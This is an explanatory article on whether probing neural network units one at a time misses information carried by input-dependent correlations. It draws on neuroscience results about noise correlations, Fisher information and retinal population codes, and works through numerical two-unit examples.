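# Does probing a neural network one unit at a time miss information carried by correlations between units?

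## What does it mean for correlations between units to depend on the input?

A population code represents information in the joint activity of many neurons. For a long time neuroscientists recorded neurons one at a time, and much of what they know about the senses comes from those recordings. When they record many neurons at once, they can also measure whether the neurons fluctuate together and whether that shared fluctuation changes with what the animal sees or hears. If it does, the group can carry information that no single neuron carries.

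A similar issue arises in artificial neural networks, whose internal state is a long list of numbers. One common way to find out what this state represents is to score each entry, or "unit", separately for how closely it tracks some property of the input, such as the language of a text. Because each score leaves out the other units, this method could miss information in the relations between units. It could also give several units high scores for the same information.

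### Tuning and noise

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes a classic example from Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. Many neurons there fire electrical pulses, called spikes, at a rate that depends on the orientation of an edge in front of the animal. A neuron's tuning curve plots its average response against orientation. The curve is roughly bell-shaped and peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation. One neuron's average response can leave the orientation ambiguous, because an edge ten degrees to one side of the peak produces the same average as an edge ten degrees to the other. The response of a second neuron with a different preferred orientation can distinguish the two.

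The average is only part of the story, since the same edge produces a different number of spikes each time. Josić, Doiron and colleagues (2008), in *Stimulus-dependent correlations and population codes*, write the response of neuron i to a stimulus θ as

rᵢ(θ) = fᵢ(θ) + ηᵢ(θ)

where fᵢ is the tuning curve and ηᵢ is the deviation from it on one particular trial. The deviations average to zero. Their variance measures how widely the responses spread around the mean, and it too can differ from one stimulus to another.

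Neuroscientists call these deviations noise, but they need not be random. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, call a response noisy if it varies between trials with an identical stimulus. The cause may be chemical randomness in the cell, or deterministic activity elsewhere in the brain that has nothing to do with the stimulus. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* also counts variation in the outside world that is irrelevant to the task. This wider definition is the useful one for an artificial network that always returns the same activations for the same input, because the deviations must then come from differences among inputs that share the property of interest.

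### Signal correlation and noise correlation

*Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of correlation between neurons. Signal correlation compares their tuning curves, which give each neuron's average response to each stimulus. Two neurons that both prefer near-vertical edges have a positive signal correlation because both averages rise as the edge turns towards vertical. Noise correlation compares the neurons' deviations from their averages while the stimulus is fixed. Over many presentations of the same vertical edge, it is positive if both neurons tend to exceed their averages on the same trials, and negative if one tends to exceed its average when the other falls short.

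An experimenter can calculate signal correlation from neurons recorded on different days, since it depends only on their average responses. Measuring noise correlation requires recording both neurons on the same trials. Neither correlation determines the other, so a pair with nearly identical tuning may have a positive, negative, or zero noise correlation.

The usual measure of noise correlation is the correlation coefficient ρ, which runs from −1 to +1. Josić and colleagues point out that many earlier theoretical studies assumed that ρ was the same for every stimulus. A correlation is input-dependent when ρ is a function of the stimulus, ρ(θ), as the mean and variance already were in those studies. Neuroscientists usually call these correlations "stimulus-dependent" or "stimulus-modulated".

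### Two neurons, two stimuli

Suppose that two neurons each fire 10 spikes per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 2, under both stimulus A and stimulus B. Their noise correlation is +0.8 under A and −0.8 under B. If we plot each trial as a dot, with the first neuron's count on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical, the trials under A form a narrow cloud that rises from lower left to upper right. The trials under B form a cloud of the same size and shape that slopes downward. The two clouds cross at their common centre, (10, 10), like the strokes of an X.

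Looking at the first neuron alone means projecting every dot onto the horizontal axis. Both clouds then have the same bell-shaped distribution, with the same mean and spread, so no analysis of that neuron's counts can separate A from B. The same is true of the second neuron.

Using both counts together works better. The better guess is A if both counts are above 10 or both are below, and B if one is above and the other below. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the stimuli are equally frequent, no other rule does better, and this one is right on about 80% of trials. Some trials are much more informative than others. Counts of 13 and 13 make A more than 20,000 times as likely as B, counts of 11 and 11 make it only about three times as likely, and counts of 10 and 13 make the two equally likely. Someone who watched many trials with the same stimulus could estimate the correlation and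 identify the stimulus with near certainty, but an animal often has to act on a single trial.

Averbeck and colleagues mention this same arrangement, with one cloud at +45° and the other at −45°, as an extreme possibility. More often the means change too, and then finding that a correlation depends on the input isn't enough to show that it carries extra information. *Role of correlations in population coding* (Latham and Roudi, 2011) gives the example of two neurons that fire in synchrony more often whenever their firing rates rise. The synchrony depends on the stimulus, but the brain could ignore it and use the rates, which are typically far easier to estimate.

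### Two measures of information

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another. For a stimulus s and a response r,

I(r; s) = H(s) − H(s | r)

where H(s), the entropy of the stimulus, is the uncertainty about it beforehand and H(s | r) is the average uncertainty that remains once the response is known. With A and B equally likely, H(s) is one bit, the amount that settles a fair yes-or-no question. Each neuron in the example carries exactly zero bits about which stimulus occurred. The rule of checking whether the two counts fall on the same side of 10 yields about 0.27 bits, and the counts themselves hold somewhat more, since they also indicate how far to trust the guess. These figures depend on how often each stimulus occurs. If A came up on 99 trials out of 100, there would be little uncertainty to remove in the first place.

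Fisher information suits a stimulus that varies continuously, such as an angle. It measures how precisely the response pins down a small change around a particular value θ:

J(θ) = E[ −d²/dθ² log p(r | θ) ]

Here p(r | θ) is the probability of response r when the stimulus is θ, and E is an average over responses. The larger J is, the more sharply the probability of the observed response falls as θ moves away from its true value. No unbiased estimate of θ, meaning one that is right on average, can have a variance below 1/J. Unlike mutual information, J has a separate value at each stimulus. For a neuron with constant noise, J is zero at the peak of the tuning curve, where a small turn of the edge leaves the average response unchanged, and largest where the curve is steepest.

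Kriegeskorte and Wei note that when neurons have independent noise, the Fisher information of the population is the sum of the individual neurons' Fisher information. When the noise is correlated, scoring neurons one at a time and adding the results can overestimate or underestimate the population's information.

### Probes, and what counts as a unit

The nearest thing to these measurements in artificial networks is probing. As Belinkov (2021) describes it in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains a second model, the probe, to predict a property z of the input from those activations alone. The network stays frozen. The property might be a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a sentence. Belinkov describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the property,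 an estimate that depends on both the kind of probe and the data.

The kind of probe matters because a poor result has two possible causes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, observe that low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it. Their standard example of a simple probe is the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, adds a constant, and turns the result into a prediction. (Even a very accurate probe leaves open whether the network itself makes any use of the property.)

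A linear probe can miss information carried by the two neurons above, because every weighted sum of their counts has the same average under A as under B. With enough data, a linear probe fitted by logistic regression, the usual method, would end up with weights of zero and perform at chance. Choosing the weights and cut-off to maximise accuracy raises it to only about 62%, a gain that is possible because the sum's spread still differs between A and B. A quadratic probe, which can also use the product of the two counts, reaches the full 80%. Josić and colleagues point out that, in general, when only the correlations between neurons change with the stimulus, recovering the information requires a nonlinear readout.

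Unit-by-unit probing is even more restrictive because it scores each unit separately. For example, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) looks for neurons specific to particular languages. The method counts how often each neuron activates on text in each language, turns those frequencies into a probability distribution, and computes its entropy. Low entropy means that the neuron is active mainly for one or two languages. After some filtering, the method keeps the 1 to 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy. These scores would stay the same if different neurons fired together within a language, as long as each neuron fired equally often.

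The word "unit" can refer to different parts of a network. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Part of each layer is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It expands the residual stream into a much longer list, passes each entry separately through a nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative values to zero), then compresses the result and adds it back to the residual stream. A unit can be an entry in the longer list, called a hidden neuron, or an entry in the residual stream, called a residual-stream coordinate.

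The MLP treats each hidden neuron separately, which gives those axes a special role in the computation. The residual stream has no such step, so one can in principle change its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get an identical model, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains. The paper generally reserves the word "neuron" for axes like those in the MLP's hidden layer. In practice, however, training does make some residual coordinates special, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes similar tuning along individual coordinates in independently trained models. A single residual coordinate can therefore be meaningful, though the architecture does not guarantee it.

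Because the axes can be rotated, whether information lies in a correlation can depend on which axes we choose. If we replace the two counts with two new units, their sum and their difference, the new units are uncorrelated under both A and B. The sum spreads three times as widely under A as under B, and the difference three times as widely under B as under A. The old counts can be recovered from the new ones, so no information is lost, but information that was invisible in either count alone now appears in the spread of each new unit. Either new unit alone permits a correct guess on about 74% of trials, though a score that compares only averages would still find nothing. Where the axes are arbitrary, a finding that single units miss something may therefore reflect the choice of axes as much as the network. This objection is weaker for hidden neurons, because the nonlinearity fixes their axes.

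### Falling short of what?

Any score computed from one unit depends only on how that unit's activations are distributed for each value of the property. Multiplying the units' distributions for a given value gives the joint distribution the population would have if its units were independent at that value. Latham and Roudi use this approximation as a baseline for real neurons. In the A/B example, the product is the same round cloud for both stimuli, so it carries no information about which one occurred. Many populations can share the same single-unit distributions yet differ widely in how much information they carry about the property.

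Whether single-unit scores underestimate the information therefore depends on the readout they are compared with. A linear probe over all the units may do better than the best single unit just by pooling many weak signals, even if no correlation changes with the input. A quadratic probe can also pick up changes in spread and pairwise correlation. The upper limit is the full mutual information, which no particular probe is sure to reach. Belinkov reports an unresolved dispute over how complex a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the mutual information, while Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes can score well by memorising their training data.

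The answer also depends on the property being probed. Suppose a third stimulus, C, raises both neurons' averages from 10 to 16 and leaves their standard deviations at 2. Either neuron alone can then separate C from A on about 93% of trials, but still can't tell A from B. If the second neuron were an exact copy of the first, each would still separate C from A equally well, and adding their scores would count the same information twice.

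## How can changing correlations add, remove or reshape information?

Only the correlation changed between stimuli A and B. In most populations, the means, variances and correlations all change with the stimulus, and even a constant correlation can affect how much the means reveal about it. Fisher information helps to separate these effects because it splits into two terms for Gaussian responses.

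### The mean term and the covariance term

Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, start from this formula, and Josić and colleagues apply it to correlations that change with the stimulus:

J(θ) = f′ᵀ Q⁻¹ f′ + ½ Tr[(Q⁻¹Q′)²]

Here f′ is a column listing the slope of each neuron's tuning curve at θ. The superscript ᵀ turns the column into a row so that the product is a single number. Q is the covariance matrix, a square table with each neuron's variance vᵢ on the diagonal and each pair's covariance, ρᵢⱼ√(vᵢvⱼ), in the other entries. Q⁻¹ is the inverse of Q, Q′ contains the rate of change of each entry of Q with θ, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix that follows it.

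The mean term, f′ᵀQ⁻¹f′, is the linear Fisher information. It is large when a small change in the stimulus moves the mean responses in a direction with little noise. A weighted sum of the responses can extract all of it. The best weights are proportional to Q⁻¹f′, and the variance of the resulting estimate is one divided by the mean term (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016, *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*). These weights are best only near one value of θ, so a readout that must use the same weights for every stimulus may do worse.

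The covariance term, ½Tr[(Q⁻¹Q′)²], is zero unless some variance or covariance changes with the stimulus. Extracting the information it measures requires a quadratic readout, which can use squares and products of responses.

Josić and colleagues note that the mean term gives the error of the best linear estimate for any response distribution with those means and covariances, Gaussian or not. The covariance term, however, depends on the Gaussian assumption. For example, a single neuron with Poisson spike counts has a variance equal to its mean f, so the Gaussian formula gives f′²/f from the mean and a further ½(f′/f)² from the changing variance. The true Fisher information is just f′²/f, so the formula is 50% too high when the neuron averages one spike, but only 2% too high at 25 spikes. Other distributions hold more information than the formula gives.

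### Two units with a fixed correlation

The algebra is the same for neurons and for entries in an activation vector, so take any two units, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.6 that does not depend on the stimulus. The covariance term is then zero. If the two means have slopes a and b, the mean term works out as

J = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

The units' individual scores are a² and b². A slope of 1 means a unit's average response rises by one standard deviation when θ rises by 1.

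| Slopes (a, b) | Separate scores, added | Both units together | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.56 | r₁ − 0.6r₂ |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.25 | r₁ + r₂ |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 5 | r₁ − r₂ |

With slopes (1, 0), the second unit's mean doesn't depend on the stimulus, so the unit scores zero on its own. But it shares noise with the first unit. Taking the first unit's response and subtracting 0.6 times the second unit's deviation from its mean removes the predictable part of the first unit's noise. This cuts the variance from 1 to 0.64, which raises the information to 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

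With slopes (1, 1), a change in the stimulus moves both units the same way, and so does the shared noise. The best linear readout adds the units, but their sum has a variance of 3.2, compared with 2 if the units were independent. The variance of an estimate of θ from this pair therefore can't be lower than 0.8, whereas adding the units' separate scores would give a limit of 0.5.

With slopes (1, −1), the stimulus moves the units in opposite directions while the noise still moves them together. Taking the difference doubles the signal and cancels most of the noise. The difference changes by 2 when θ increases by 1 and has a variance of 0.8, so the information is 2²/0.8 = 5.

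Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014) prove a general version of this pattern, the sign rule, in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*. They define the signal correlation between two neurons as positive if their mean responses change in the same direction at the stimulus in question, whatever their tuning curves do elsewhere. If every pair's noise correlation has the opposite sign to its signal correlation, the population has more linear Fisher information than it would with independent noise. The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any set of tuning curves.

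The converse holds only for weak correlations. Suppose the slopes are 1 and 0.5, so the separate scores add up to 1.25. A positive correlation breaks the sign rule, and at first it reduces the information. At ρ = 0.5 the pair has an information of 1, the same as the better unit alone. But the information is back to 1.25 at ρ = 0.8 and reaches 1.84 at ρ = 0.9. The noise in the two units is then so similar that subtracting one unit's activity from the other's removes most of it, while the slopes differ enough for some signal to remain.

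Hu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the information function being convex (bowl-shaped) in the correlations. If information initially rises along a path away from independence, it keeps rising, but if it initially falls, it can reach a minimum and then rise. Convexity also means that the best possible correlations lie at the edge of the permitted set. (Not every combination is permitted. If neuron 1 correlates strongly with neurons 2 and 3, for example, those two can't be strongly anticorrelated.) In one of their three-neuron examples, the best correlations lie in a region that violates the sign rule, so knowing which pairs obey the rule is not enough to determine whether correlations help a population.

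Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) show in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* that a new neuron leaves the linear information unchanged only if its slope equals a particular combination of the existing neurons' slopes, set by its noise correlations with them. For two units of equal variance, the new slope must be ρ times the old one, which gives the 0.5 in the example above. Any other slope adds information, including a slope of zero if the noise is correlated.

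### When only the correlation changes

Now set both slopes to zero and keep both variances at 1, but let ρ change with θ at a rate ρ′. The mean term vanishes. Q has rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1), so Q′ has rows (0, ρ′) and (ρ′, 0). Multiplying gives

Q⁻¹Q′ = ρ′/(1 − ρ²) × [rows (−ρ, 1) and (1, −ρ)]

Squaring the bracketed matrix puts 1 + ρ² in both diagonal places. The trace adds the two, the factor of ½ halves the result, and what remains is

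J = ρ′²(1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)²

This is pure correlation coding, and as with stimuli A and B, each unit scores zero on its own. The pair's information is ρ′² at ρ = 0, 3.32ρ′² at ρ = 0.6, and about 50ρ′² at ρ = 0.9.

The steep rise comes from the difference between the units, which has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). When ρ is high, this variance is small, so a slight increase in ρ shrinks it by a large fraction. At ρ = 0.6, the difference accounts for 94% of the information and the sum accounts for the rest.

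If x and y are the deviations of the two units from their means, the best readout of a change in their correlation ρ is (1 + ρ²)xy − ρ(x² + y²). The average of the product xy is the correlation, but the product alone recovers just 22% of the information at ρ = 0.6. The squared terms help distinguish a change in correlation from a trial on which both deviations happened to be large, even though neither unit's variance changes.

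Changing correlations can also remove information. Suppose that ρ stays at 0.6 while both variances rise by 20% per unit of θ. The covariance term is then 0.04. If ρ also rises by 0.08 per unit of θ, the covariance term drops to about 0.031. This happens because the variance of the difference is 2v(1 − ρ), and the 20% rise in v cancels, to first order, the 20% fall in 1 − ρ from 0.4 towards 0.32. The spread of the difference therefore stops changing with θ, to first order. In Josić and colleagues' formula for a pair, part of the correlation's contribution is negative when correlation and variance rise together.

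### Shaping and coding

Josić and colleagues use "correlation coding" for the part of the information that depends on ρ′, the rate at which the correlation changes with the stimulus. They use "correlation shaping" for the effect of ρ itself, at a given stimulus, on the information carried by the means and variances. All the values in the table above come from correlation shaping.

A correlation that varies with the input can increase the information available from the units' mean responses. Consider two units with bell-shaped tuning curves whose peaks are some distance apart. Between the peaks, one mean rises while the other falls, as with slopes (1, −1). To the left of both peaks, the means rise together, as with slopes (1, 1). A fixed correlation of +0.6 gives an information of 5 between the peaks and 1.25 outside them, and a fixed correlation of −0.6 does the reverse. If the correlation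 is +0.6 between the peaks and −0.6 outside them, the information is 5 in both places. In the middle of either range, the correlation can be locally constant (ρ′ = 0), so none of the gain there is correlation coding. The gain comes from the correlation taking the more useful value for each stimulus, and a linear readout suited to that stimulus gets the full benefit.

Even when correlations change with the input and give the population more information as a result, a quadratic probe may be unnecessary. If the gain comes from how the correlations shape the mean term, weighted sums are enough.

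For two neurons, Josić and colleagues expect shaping to matter much more than coding, for two reasons. First, when correlations are weak, the mean term changes in proportion to ρ, while the covariance term changes in proportion to ρ². Second, if a neuron's variance equals its mean, as it roughly does for many spike counts, then at an average of 25 spikes the changing mean carries 50 times as much information as the changing variance. The correlation's rate of change, ρ′, is also typically small. In the example with slopes (1, 0), the correlation would have to change by about 0.69 per unit of θ for coding to match the 1.56 that comes from the means. That is about a third of the range from −1 to +1 for each standard deviation the mean moves.

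Changing correlations can contribute more information than the mean term when ρ is close to 1. With zero slopes and constant variances, the pair's information approaches 2ρ′²/(1 − ρ²)², which grows faster than the mean term as ρ approaches 1. This growth requires the correlation to keep changing at such high values. In some neuron models it levels off there, and the mean term may remain larger.

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe a related way to split mutual information into three parts, without assuming Gaussian responses. The first part is the information that neurons with the same individual responses but no noise correlations would carry. The second is carried by the noise correlations themselves and is never negative. The third comes from the interaction between signal and noise correlations and can be positive or negative. For the X-shaped clouds of stimuli A and B, the first and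 third parts are zero, so the noise correlations carry all the information.

However, the two schemes do not match part by part. For Gaussian responses, the part that Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke assign to noise correlations can be above zero even when ρ is the same for every stimulus, as long as the means differ. This is because correlated noise makes some joint responses more likely and others less likely than independent noise does, and which responses these are depends on the mean. The measured "contribution of correlations" therefore depends on the definition used.

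### From pairs to large populations

Results for pairs of neurons don't reliably predict results for populations. Josić and colleagues say their small-population analysis holds only up to roughly 1/ρ neurons, where ρ is the correlation between neurons. For a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten neurons.

In the simplest large population, the neurons are identical, their responses all rise with the stimulus, and every pair has a positive noise correlation. Averaging across neurons cannot remove the noise they share. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke calculate that with a correlation of 0.1, the squared signal-to-noise ratio for telling two stimuli apart is about 9 for 100 neurons and 10 for 1,000, compared with 100 and 1,000 for independent neurons.

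Abbott and Dayan showed that this result depends on the neurons being alike. In their model, the tuning curves differ and cover the range of stimuli, while every pair of neurons has the same correlation c and every neuron has the same noise variance. The information then grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and for a large population with symmetrically arranged tuning curves it is 1/(1 − c) times what independent neurons would carry. The shared noise raises or lowers the activity of all the neurons together, whereas a change in the stimulus raises some and lowers others, so a readout that compares neurons can cancel the shared noise.

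Josić and colleagues extend this to input-dependent correlations by writing the correlation between neurons i and j as sᵢ(θ)sⱼ(θ). Each neuron's deviation then behaves like a mixture of one fluctuation z, common to the entire population, and a private fluctuation ξᵢ:

ηᵢ = √vᵢ [ sᵢz + √(1 − sᵢ²) ξᵢ ]

A large population pins down z almost exactly, so a linear readout can subtract it. With symmetric tuning curves the subtraction costs almost no signal, because z moves the neurons on both sides of the stimulus in the same direction, while a shift in the stimulus moves them in opposite directions. Only the private noise remains, with variance vᵢ(1 − sᵢ²), and the mean term becomes approximately

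J_mean ≈ Σᵢ (fᵢ′)² / [vᵢ(1 − sᵢ²)]

The numerator is largest for neurons on the steep flanks of their tuning curves. If those neurons share the most noise, more of their noise can be removed and the information rises, so which neurons share noise matters more than the total amount of correlation.

To isolate that effect, Josić and colleagues compared populations with the same average correlation, 0.1. In one population of each pair the correlations depended on the stimulus, and in the other they did not. They tried three relationships between correlation and firing rate:

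- When correlation rose with firing rate, linear information was about 21% higher than in the matched population.
- When correlation first rose with firing rate and then fell, so that it peaked among the neurons on the steep flanks, linear information was about 29% higher.
- When correlation fell as firing rate rose, linear information was about 7% lower.

No pair's correlation exceeded about 0.45. If the average correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the differences would typically more than double. These are all shaping effects, available to a linear readout. For this kind of population, the covariance term stayed much smaller than the mean term.

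This is consistent with the two-unit example, even though positive correlation between similarly tuned units did harm there. In a symmetric population, each pair of units whose responses move in the same direction has a counterpart whose responses move in opposite directions, so the harm to one pair offsets the gain to the other. This leaves the benefit of making noise removable.

### Correlations that decay with distance

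That cancellation requires neurons with very different preferences to share noise as strongly as neurons with similar preferences. Josić and colleagues next made the correlation weaker between neurons whose preferred stimuli are further apart, again keeping the average at 0.1. The mean term then generally levels off as the population grows, and the effect of stimulus dependence changes sign.

If neurons are lined up by preferred stimulus, the population's response forms a hill of activity. Noise common to the whole population raises or lowers the hill without moving it. Noise shared only among neighbours can raise one flank but not the other, which looks much like the hill sliding sideways. A real change in the stimulus also slides the hill sideways, so comparing neurons with each other cannot distinguish this noise from a stimulus change.

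If correlation rises with firing rate under these conditions, it strengthens the noise shared by the similarly tuned neurons that respond most to the current stimulus, where shared noise reduces information most. With strong decay, Josić and colleagues found about half as much linear information as in the matched population with fixed correlations. If correlation falls with firing rate, this noise weakens and linear information roughly doubles. Whether a given dependence of correlation on firing rate increases or reduces information therefore depends on the population.

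Decay also changes which term matters more. As the mean term levels off, the covariance term can keep growing, and it comes to dominate in large populations, especially when the correlations have a shorter range. A linear readout would then miss most of the information. Josić and colleagues recalculated the covariance term with every ρ′ set to zero and found that correlation coding explained nearly all the difference between populations with stimulus-dependent correlations and those with fixed ones.

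The covariance term can be large even when correlations contribute little to it. In *Correlation Codes in Neuronal Populations*, Shamir and Sompolinsky had already studied a population whose mean responses carry no information. Its covariance term grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but for large populations it is almost equal to that of independent neurons whose variances change with the stimulus. The contribution of the correlations levels off at a small value. The correlation coefficients in this model are fixed, so the covariances change only because the variances do. Shamir and Sompolinsky report the same conclusion for other models in which the correlations depend on the stimulus.

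This difference matters for unit-by-unit probing because a score based on a unit's full distribution can detect a changing variance but not correlation coding. A large covariance term therefore means that a linear readout will miss information, though single-unit scores may not.

Shamir and Sompolinsky's readout also shows that correlations can obscure information that single neurons carry. Squaring each response and combining the squares gives an error that stops shrinking as neurons are added, because the squares share noise. Their readout therefore removes the fluctuations that vary smoothly across the population before squaring. This removes most of the shared noise but leaves each neuron's private variability, which still depends on the stimulus. The precision of the estimate then grows with the population, though it stays below the Fisher limit.

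### Correlations that limit information

The hill that slides sideways is a special case of a more general limit. Suppose that the stimulus itself jitters slightly from trial to trial, with variance ε, before any neuron responds. Each response shifts by its slope times the jitter, and this adds εf′f′ᵀ to the covariance matrix: for each pair of neurons, ε times the product of their slopes. Neuroscientists call correlations of this form differential, or information-limiting, correlations. If the population would have linear information J₀ without them, then with them it has

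J_mean = J₀ / (1 + εJ₀)

However large J₀ becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ε.

If units have a slope of 1, independent noise of variance 1, and a jitter of ε = 0.01, each pair has a correlation of only about 0.01. A hundred such units have a linear information of 50, compared with 100 for independent units. Ten thousand have a linear information of 99, but their separate scores add up to about 9,900, which overstates the information by a factor of about 100. For a pair, the sum would be about 1% too high, which few experiments could detect.

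Kohn and colleagues describe two ways such correlations can arise without jitter in the outside world. A large population may get its input from a much smaller one, as the visual cortex does from the eye, or an earlier stage of processing may discard information. In both cases the later population can't hold more information than it receives, so its neurons must share the errors in its input.

*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* argues that information in a large population is limited by its input, even though the formula itself limits only the mean term and the covariance term could grow with the population. Models in which quadratic information grows without end leave out the source of the large population's input. When a smaller population supplies that input, the brain cannot have more information than it receives, however complex the readout. Correlation coding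 can then change the form of the available information, but cannot raise the total above what the input supplied.

Theorists had proposed that differential correlations are the only kind that can impose such a cap. According to Moosavi and colleagues, the original proof covered only particular covariance matrices. Their own proof covers samples of increasing size from one fixed population: if the linear information in those samples keeps rising towards a finite limit, the covariance must contain a differential part. (Whether the mouse visual cortex has a cap is in dispute: Moosavi and colleagues find none, while Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, estimate a small amount of limiting noise.)

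The size of the measured correlations is a poor guide to their importance, because even a tiny differential part can be decisive. Whether correlations add or remove information can also depend on how many neurons an experimenter includes. Kohn and colleagues simulated a population in which correlations increased the information in groups of tens of neurons but greatly reduced it in groups of thousands.

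## How much does this matter in real brains?

Estimates from recordings range from almost no effect to a factor of two. Some of the largest estimates come from the retina, where experimenters have also traced how the circuit produces correlations that change with the stimulus.

### Direction-selective cells in the retina

Retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's output to the brain. One class responds to moving edges and has four subtypes, each responding most strongly to motion in one of four directions 90 degrees apart. In *Direction-Selective Circuits Shape Noise to Ensure a Precise Population Code*, Zylberberg, Cafaro and colleagues (2016) recorded 14 neighbouring pairs of these cells in mouse retinas while bars of light moved in eight directions. The noise correlations were mostly positive and varied with the direction of motion. In one pair, the correlation was 0.52 for one direction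 and 0.80 for another. Correlations tended to be highest when both cells fired strongly, whatever their subtypes.

To find out why, Zylberberg and colleagues measured the excitatory and inhibitory inputs to both cells of nine pairs almost simultaneously. Their results fit a simple circuit in which noise from earlier in the retina reaches both cells, and each input pathway multiplies it by a gain equal to the pathway's mean input for the current direction. Private noise enters after the gain, so the shared noise outweighs it and produces a strong correlation only when the gains are high. Fluctuations shared between one cell's excitation and the other's inhibition reduced the correlation between the cells' spikes, but only by about a third.

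Since the gain grows with the mean response, a shared fluctuation raises or lowers all the responses by roughly the same percentage. As in Abbott and Dayan's model, comparing the cells' responses can largely cancel this noise when reading out direction. Contrast would be harder to read out, because higher contrast raises the activity of all the cells together, much as the noise does.

Fourteen pairs can't show how a population behaves, so Zylberberg and colleagues built a model of eight cells, two of each subtype. They estimate that at least eight cells sample any small region of the retina. They fitted the model's 13 free parameters to 15 measured quantities. The model population had more than twice as much linear Fisher information with its correlations intact as it did after they shuffled trials to remove them. In *Correlated noise and the retina's population code for direction*, Shea-Brown,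 Zylberberg and colleagues also describe the effect as roughly doubling coding precision.

When Zylberberg and colleagues fixed each pair's correlation at its own average over all directions, the information fell back to a relatively low level. This comparison is stricter than that of Josić and colleagues, who gave every pair the same fixed correlation. The result shows that the benefit depended on correlations changing with the stimulus, not just on some pairs being more correlated than others.

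The benefit was hard to see in pairs of cells. Two cells with the same preferred direction had positive noise correlations, which break the sign rule, and removing the correlations had only a modest effect on pairs in general. Average correlations can be equally misleading. In a larger simulated population, correlations increased the information even though they averaged only 0.11 over all pairs and stimuli, similar to typical values in the cortex. The correlation between two cells could reach 0.8 when both fired at their maximum.

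All this is correlation shaping, so a linear readout suited to the current direction gets the full benefit.

*Structures of Neural Correlation and How They Favor Coding* (Franke et al., 2016) found similar improvements using larger simultaneous recordings from the rabbit retina. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* (Paris, Hubert et al., 2026) reanalysed these data, which cover 36 directions with 100 repeats of each. The reanalysis used 648 overlapping groups of four cells, one of each subtype, drawn from 82 cells in seven experiments. The real correlations gave a moderate but systematic improvement over shuffled trials, and it was about the same for every direction.

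This conflicts less with a doubling of Fisher information than it seems to, because Paris and colleagues measured mutual information. Once a population already identifies the direction fairly precisely, doubling its Fisher information adds only about half a bit of mutual information.

Shared variation can also come from the stimulus itself. Kühn and Gollisch (2019), in *Activity Correlations between Direction-Selective Retinal Ganglion Cells Synergistically Enhance Motion Decoding*, showed moving textures to salamander retinas. Each cell responded to changes in brightness as well as to motion, so its response alone was ambiguous. Together, cells with different preferred directions resolved the ambiguity and carried more information about motion than the sum of their separate contributions. Comparing the cells helps cancel the effect of brightness, just as comparing the two units with slopes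 (1, −1) helped cancel their shared noise.

### Ignoring correlations when decoding

A shuffle test compares real responses with artificial ones that have no noise correlations. Another test compares two decoders on the real responses, one that takes the correlations into account and one that treats the neurons as independent.

The two tests measure different things. When two units each have a slope of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, shuffling raises the information from 1.25 to 2, so the correlation reduces information. But a decoder that ignores the correlation loses nothing, because the best readout weights the units equally with or without it. When the slopes are 1 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.9, the best weighted sum extracts 1.84, compared with 1.25 after shuffling, so the correlation adds information. A decoder that assumes the units are independent extracts only 0.73, less than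 the better unit provides alone.

Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, found this failure in the rat retina. They recorded ganglion cells responding to a flickering checkerboard in light as bright as day and as dim as moonlight. They then used two decoders to estimate the changing brightness of one square from the spikes of a central cell and its neighbours. Both decoders relied on a statistical model of how the cells respond. In the coupled model, each cell's spikes could affect the predicted firing of its neighbours, which reproduced the noise correlations. The independent model left out these links between cells.

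They studied two types of cell that respond to darkening, called OFF-brisk transient and OFF-brisk sustained:

| Cell type and light level | Groups of cells | Extra information from the coupled decoder | How often one cell beat the independent decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, daylight | 55 | 22% | 50% |
| Transient, moonlight | 37 | 105% | 83% |
| Sustained, daylight | 37 | 3% | 19% |
| Sustained, moonlight | 20 | 4% | 28% |

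Earlier studies of the retina in daylight found that ignoring correlations loses between 0 and 20% of the decoded information. The 22% gain for transient cells in daylight is consistent with this, since it corresponds to a loss of about 18%. The moonlight figure corresponds to a loss of about half. Noise correlations between neighbouring transient cells were more than twice as strong in moonlight as in daylight. In either light, those between sustained cells were at most about a quarter as strong as those between transient cells.

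In the moonlight groups where a single transient cell did better than the independent decoder, that cell provided 75% more information on average. Ruda and colleagues attribute this to overcounting. If a cell and all its neighbours fire together, a decoder that treats them as independent counts each cell's firing as separate evidence and estimates a large drop in brightness. The actual drop is probably smaller if the cells share much of their noise.

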